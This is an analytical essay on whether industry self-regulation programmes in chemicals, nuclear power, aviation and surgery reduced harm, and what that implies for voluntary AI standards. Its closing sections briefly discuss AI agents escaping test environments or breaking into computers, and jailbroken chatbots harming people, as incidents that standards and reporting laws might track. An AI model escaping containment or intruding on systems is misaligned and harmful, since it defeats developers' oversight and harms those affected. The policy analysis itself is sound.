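Cyber Essentials probably prevents some attacks, because it requires specific measures that block common methods. This makes a causal effect easier to believe than for a standard that lets the company choose its own controls. The government commissioned an independent evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). According to CyberSmart's account of it, 80% of those surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common attack. This is encouraging, but it is the opinion of people who had chosen to get certified.

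### What carries over to AI

The American injury study is a good reason to take ISO/IEC 42001 seriously, because it suggests that documented responsibilities and regular audits can reduce harm even when a standard sets no target for doing so. But nobody knows which parts of the process helped, as the chair of ISO's committee on workplace safety acknowledged on LRQA's podcast. The benefit might carry over to AI if it came from giving staff time to fix known hazards, but it might not if it came from decades of knowledge about guardrails and protective clothing, since developers have no equally settled list of ways to contain an AI agent.

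Measuring the effect of ISO/IEC 42001 on AI incidents would also be much harder than measuring the effect of a workplace safety standard on injuries. Workplace injuries are common, employers must by law record them, and an injury such as a broken arm counts the same at every company. Serious AI incidents are rare, and developers and governments disagree about what counts as one.

A researcher would need about 640 incidents across two groups with equal exposure to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the incidents are independent. Three hundred certified workplaces and 300 others would reach that total in a year if each averaged slightly more than one injury. If all AI developers together had 20 comparable incidents a year, collecting 640 would take 32 years, and the models would be very different by then.

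Smaller faults, such as ignored alerts, would be easier to study. A certificate can cover a single department, so a developer could certify its testing teams to ISO/IEC 42001 one at a time and compare the certified teams with those still waiting.

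## Safety programmes in chemicals, nuclear power, aviation and surgery

Four older safety programmes often come up in arguments about AI standards. US chemical companies wrote codes of conduct after a disaster in India, and nuclear operators began inspecting each other's plants after a reactor meltdown. Airlines pooled their reports of near misses, and hospitals adopted a checklist for surgery. Some studies credit the chemical and surgical programmes with large reductions in harm, while others found no improvement. In nuclear power and aviation, almost every US company took part, so there are few non-participants to compare with the participants.

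### Chemical companies and pollution

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

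Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, worker safety, emergencies and dealings with customers. The codes prescribed activities but not results. For example, companies had to keep reducing their waste but set their own targets, and even a plan to use less office paper could count. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members for persistent violations but had never done so by 2000.

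*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether such a programme could work. It used data from the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, which requires plants to report their emissions whether or not they belong to Responsible Care. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

A pound of arsenic does more damage than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the smallest spill that companies must report to the authorities. One pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and line of business, and calculated how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

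Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They concluded that there was no sign the programme helped, and were more cautious about claiming that it did harm.

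The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so Responsible Care would have looked very successful without a comparison group. But non-members are an imperfect comparison. They began to improve faster after 1990, possibly because the programme drew public attention to companies outside it. In that case, comparing the two groups would understate the programme's benefits. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

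Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question with data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joins it, they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, so its Louisiana plant may join too. Any change in that plant's pollution is then more likely to come from the programme.

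They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so that increase would cancel almost four years of progress. But the draft, which covered fewer plants, had found no average change in pollution per employee, and only a few versions of its analysis showed an increase, of 7% to 9%. It therefore seems fairly certain that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, but the 15.9% estimate is much less reliable.

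King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership works as a kind of insurance. If outsiders can't easily tell members apart, a poor performer can share the group's good name and face less pressure to improve.

### Accidents at chemical plants

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covers 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and estimated that Responsible Care reduced them by 69.3% at member plants.

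In the raw figures, member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The 69.3% comes from a statistical model that estimates how many accidents the members would have had outside the programme. To correct for selection, the model uses a federal rule that made companies cut certain hazardous air pollutants. Companies with a large share of those pollutants had to reduce them anyway, so meeting Responsible Care's pollution commitments cost them little extra. The economists argue that the rule made these companies more likely to join but didn't directly affect accidents, because equipment that cleans exhaust gas doesn't prevent falls or explosions.

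That argument is reasonable, but the results depend heavily on the model. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* includes these estimates for member plants.

| Type of accident | Accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Accidents involving chemical processes or breaches related to the programme's codes | 6.70 | 0.95 |
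| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, so 6.70 of them can't have come from a total of 4.31. This contradiction probably arose because the economists estimated each row separately from only a few hundred accidents, and it shows how imprecise the figures are. The reductions in the first two rows are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant even at that level.

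A simpler method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Given the members' actual rate of 1.59, that would be a fall of about 29%. This smaller estimate is easier to believe, although matching can't remove differences that the researchers did not observe. It would still be worthwhile, and the economists value the avoided property damage at about $180 million a year.

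Responsible Care might reduce accidents without reducing pollution because accidents are expensive for the company. They damage its plant and can raise its insurance costs, and workers want to avoid them for their own safety. Chief executives also discussed safety at regional meetings, where leaders of better-run companies could press the others to improve. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies corrected for selection in different ways, which may account for part of the difference in their results.

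Critics of the early programme thought outside checks would make it more effective. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members had to obtain third-party certification.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared changes at member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically significant effect on emissions. Certification may have had a benefit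 too small to detect, but adding an outside auditor did not make a weak programme obviously effective. This matches the mixed evidence on certified management systems in general.

### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission had concluded that meeting the legal requirements was not enough, and that the industry should set and police higher standards itself. Every company licensed to run a commercial US nuclear plant has belonged to INPO ever since.

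INPO relies mainly on plant inspections. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, compare how each plant operates with INPO's standards. In 2010 they inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The operating company's chief executive receives the findings in person. INPO also gives each plant a score, which the industry's collective insurer takes into account when setting the plant's premiums, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The results are not made public, but a poor inspection can still be embarrassing and expensive for the company.

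INPO defends this secrecy in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). INPO says that inspectors depend on frank conversations with plant staff, and that people would be less candid if outsiders could misuse the reports. This is a strong argument for protecting individual statements but a weaker one for keeping every plant's score secret.

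In *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the US government's audit office (GAO) examined how that relationship affected public information. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was issuing about 90 public safety notices a year. On about 12 occasions in two years, it decided not to issue one because the Institute (INPO) had already warned the industry privately. One of these unissued notices would have covered badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. Operators still got the warning, but people living near the plants might not have known about it. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when they duplicated INPO's.

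INPO has no legal authority over its members, but in its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems. Joseph Rees considered it a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known account of the institute. The title refers to the companies' position after Three Mile Island, when another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The law can also require every reactor operator to help pay for a serious accident at one plant.

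Rees also stressed the importance of the regulator, the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC could fine an operator or close a plant, and its inspectors read INPO's reports on site. They had to check that the company had told the NRC about every significant safety problem in a report, but they were not supposed to take enforcement action based on the report. King and Lenox add that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

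The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO sometimes needed that support. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The following year, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls but did not cite the plant for a violation. Neither peer pressure nor the regulator's first visits stopped the decline, and the NRC ordered the plant to close only in March 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

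### Trends in nuclear performance

A year after the Three Mile Island accident, US reactors ran about 60% of the time, and by 2010 they ran more than 90% of the time, according to Claims Journal (2010). The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reports that by the end of 2024 the typical plant was available more than 93% of the time, and workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents were near record lows. INPO also says that emergency reactor shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and that its goal of halving serious equipment and operating problems from their 2021 level is proving difficult.

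These long-term improvements are impressive, but they can't all be attributed to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Electricity markets changed too. Davis and Wolfram (2012) compared reactors in states that deregulated electricity with reactors elsewhere, and found that deregulation and the mergers that followed were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance. INPO inspected both groups of reactors, so it can't explain the difference between them.

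The running time also measures reliability, not safety. The two often go together because a well-maintained plant breaks down less, but a company could raise its running time by postponing a repair.

No US power reactor has melted down since 1979, in very roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a yearly risk of up to about one in 1,500 per reactor. Nobody can say how far the risk fell, because the estimate for the earlier period depends on a single meltdown. The industry founded INPO in response to that meltdown, so the meltdown was bound to be counted in the "before" period. Rees's case for INPO therefore rests mainly on how the institute changed the way companies ran their plants. This is good evidence that companies put the programme into practice, but it doesn't measure how many accidents INPO prevented.

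### Near misses and accident data in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

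The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects safety reports from pilots, controllers and others. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and has no power to punish anyone. It removes names and other identifying details from the reports, then sends out warnings about hazards. To get information it might otherwise never receive, the FAA usually waives the penalty for people who break a rule unintentionally and report it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

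As with AI near misses, the number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because it also rises when people become more willing to report. Reports are useful for finding hazards, but researchers need other data to show whether those hazards became rarer.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the government and the industry formed in the late 1990s, added a systematic way to choose remedies. Its members included the FAA, NASA, airlines, aircraft makers and unions. Working groups studied past accidents of one type, such as crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. They listed what had gone wrong, proposed interventions, and estimated how many accidents each would have prevented and how practical it was. Companies then adopted the most promising ones, including warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. The FAA made those systems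 compulsory for airliners.

The team aimed to cut the fatality risk of US commercial flights by 80% in ten years. The FAA later reported that the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It attributed this to a combination of the team's work, new aircraft, new regulations and other activities.

An 83% fall in ten years is about 16% a year. If better aircraft and training would have cut the risk by 5% a year anyway (an invented figure), the risk would have fallen by 40% without the team, and the team's work would have cut the remaining risk by about 72%, still an outstanding result. But nobody knows the real background trend, and there was no group of similar US airlines outside the programme from which to estimate it.

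Fatal crashes are also so rare that the choice of dates can affect the result. In February 2009, soon after the ten years ended, a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people. No US airliner had another crash on that scale until January 2025, and such a long record makes it very likely that the risk did fall. The case that the team helped is stronger than the trend alone would suggest, because the team matched particular remedies to particular kinds of accident. If terrain warnings work, for example, crashes into terrain should decline more than other kinds.

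In 2025, a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board searched records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 85 occasions on which helicopters and commercial aircraft had come dangerously close there. These warnings had been collected but not acted on in time, despite aviation's half-century of experience with near-miss reporting.

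### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and takes a few minutes. The team goes through it before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the operation, check whether the patient needs antibiotics, and count sponges and needles to make sure none are left inside the patient. They also introduce themselves, which may make a nurse more willing to challenge a surgeon.

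Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested a one-page surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania and the United States. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

But the study had no comparison hospitals, and the staff knew that researchers were watching. The size of the improvement is also hard to explain by the safety steps alone. The share of patients who received all six basic steps that the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. If only those additional patients benefited, their complication rate would have had to fall by about 18 percentage points to produce the overall result, yet the initial average rate was just 11%. Other patients probably received some additional steps, and teamwork may have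 improved, but closer attention during the study or other changes at the hospitals may also have contributed.

In 2010, the government of Ontario, Canada, began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists, which allowed a much larger test. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

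In Ontario, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. This excludes a benefit there as large as the near-halving of deaths in the first study, but not a smaller benefit that would still be useful. A 20% cut in deaths would have saved about 150 lives in the three months after hospitals adopted the checklist.

Ontario hospitals reported using the surgical safety checklist in almost every operation. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in a commentary that they probably hadn't really used it. A nurse can tick all the boxes without the team stopping to talk. Leape's explanation is believable, since hospitals had to publish their own compliance figures and got little help with changing how teams worked. Russ and colleagues (2015) later watched operations in English hospitals and found that teams checked only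 about two-thirds of the items on average, often with some members absent.

But defenders of the checklist can't blame every bad result on poor use unless they measure use independently, because otherwise no result could count against the checklist. Poor use doesn't excuse the policy either, since a government that orders hospitals to adopt a checklist needs to know what happens after the order. In Ontario, patients' outcomes seem to have changed little.

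A trial in Norway avoided some of these problems. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in one surgical specialty after another at two hospitals, in random order, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though that drop could have been due to chance. Together with the Ontario results, this suggests that the checklist can prevent harm when hospitals introduce it carefully, and that a mandate alone doesn't ensure that they do so.

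### Five conditions compared

People who study these programmes often mention five conditions for success. The table compares the four programmes with AI at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Responsible Care | Nuclear power | Aviation | Ontario's checklist | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion possible but unused by 2000 | Peer pressure, insurance costs, regulator's penalties | FAA penalties, with protection for honest reports | Publicity about reported use | Some legal penalties; weak or none in voluntary agreements |
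| Independent inspection | None at first, compulsory certification from 2005 | INPO and NRC | FAA inspectors and accident investigators | Hospitals reported their own use | Starting at some developers |
| Outcome measurement | Government data on pollution and accidents | Common performance data | Accidents and number of flights | Hospital records | Incident counts, rarely with exposure |
| Shared liability for one member's failure | Mostly reputation | Reputation, insurance and law | Mostly public confidence | Little | Mostly reputation |
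| Regulator in reserve | Yes, but not enforcing the codes | Yes, working alongside INPO | Yes, and a member of the team | Yes, requiring public reports | Partial |

Of the four programmes, INPO is the only one in which companies regulate each other and all five conditions are clearly present. King and Lenox proposed that this kind of programme needs penalties imposed by informed outsiders. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King later added impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules to his list of what effective programmes share. The nuclear industry also had the advantage of having few companies and regulation that limited competition between them, so operators had little to lose by helping each other. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely.

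Shared liability can make companies care about each other's safety, but it can also make them care mainly about appearances. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory programme. The programme seems to have partly protected companies from each other's failures, even though the studies of pollution found no improvement. AI developers face a similar temptation, because joining a respected standards body could protect a developer's reputation after a competitor's agents break into someone's computers, whether or not the developer's own test environments are any better.

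AI is perhaps furthest from the nuclear model on insurance and regulation. AI developers have no well-known equivalent of the nuclear industry's insurance arrangement, in which a poor private inspection can raise a company's premiums. No US federal regulator licenses frontier models or stations inspectors at the companies, as the NRC does at nuclear plants, though California and the EU can enforce some rules, and the US government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Outside assessors have begun work at OpenAI, and the White House accord requires its signatories to hire auditors, but the chemical industry's experience with certification is a reason not to expect too much from auditors alone.

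None of this proves that a programme needs all five conditions. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four cases are too few to separate them. The outcomes measured also differ between cases, from pollution to deaths in hospital. Responsible Care may even have reduced accidents without outside checks or serious sanctions, though it failed to reduce pollution. The conditions were nearly the same for both outcomes, so they can't explain the difference.

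If the economists' explanation of the chemical programme's results is right, voluntary AI standards may work better for failures that are expensive for the developer. An escaped AI agent can lead to lawsuits and force a company to stop training, so developers have their own reasons to prevent escapes. When someone uses a jailbroken chatbot to harm a stranger, the developer may never find out, and the victim bears most of the harm. This kind of harm is more like pollution, which the voluntary chemical programme failed to reduce. But AI developers may not respond to incentives in the same way as chemical companies, and competition may weaken even their interest in preventing escapes.

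Researchers could study Responsible Care only because US law required members and non-members to report the same emissions in the same form, and had done so since before the programme began. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. For AI, a comparable law would require every large developer to report how many agent tests it ran and how many agents escaped, whether or not it had joined a standards body. The law would be most useful if it took effect before SAFA or another new body began work, because the first reports would then show how future members compared with other developers before joining.
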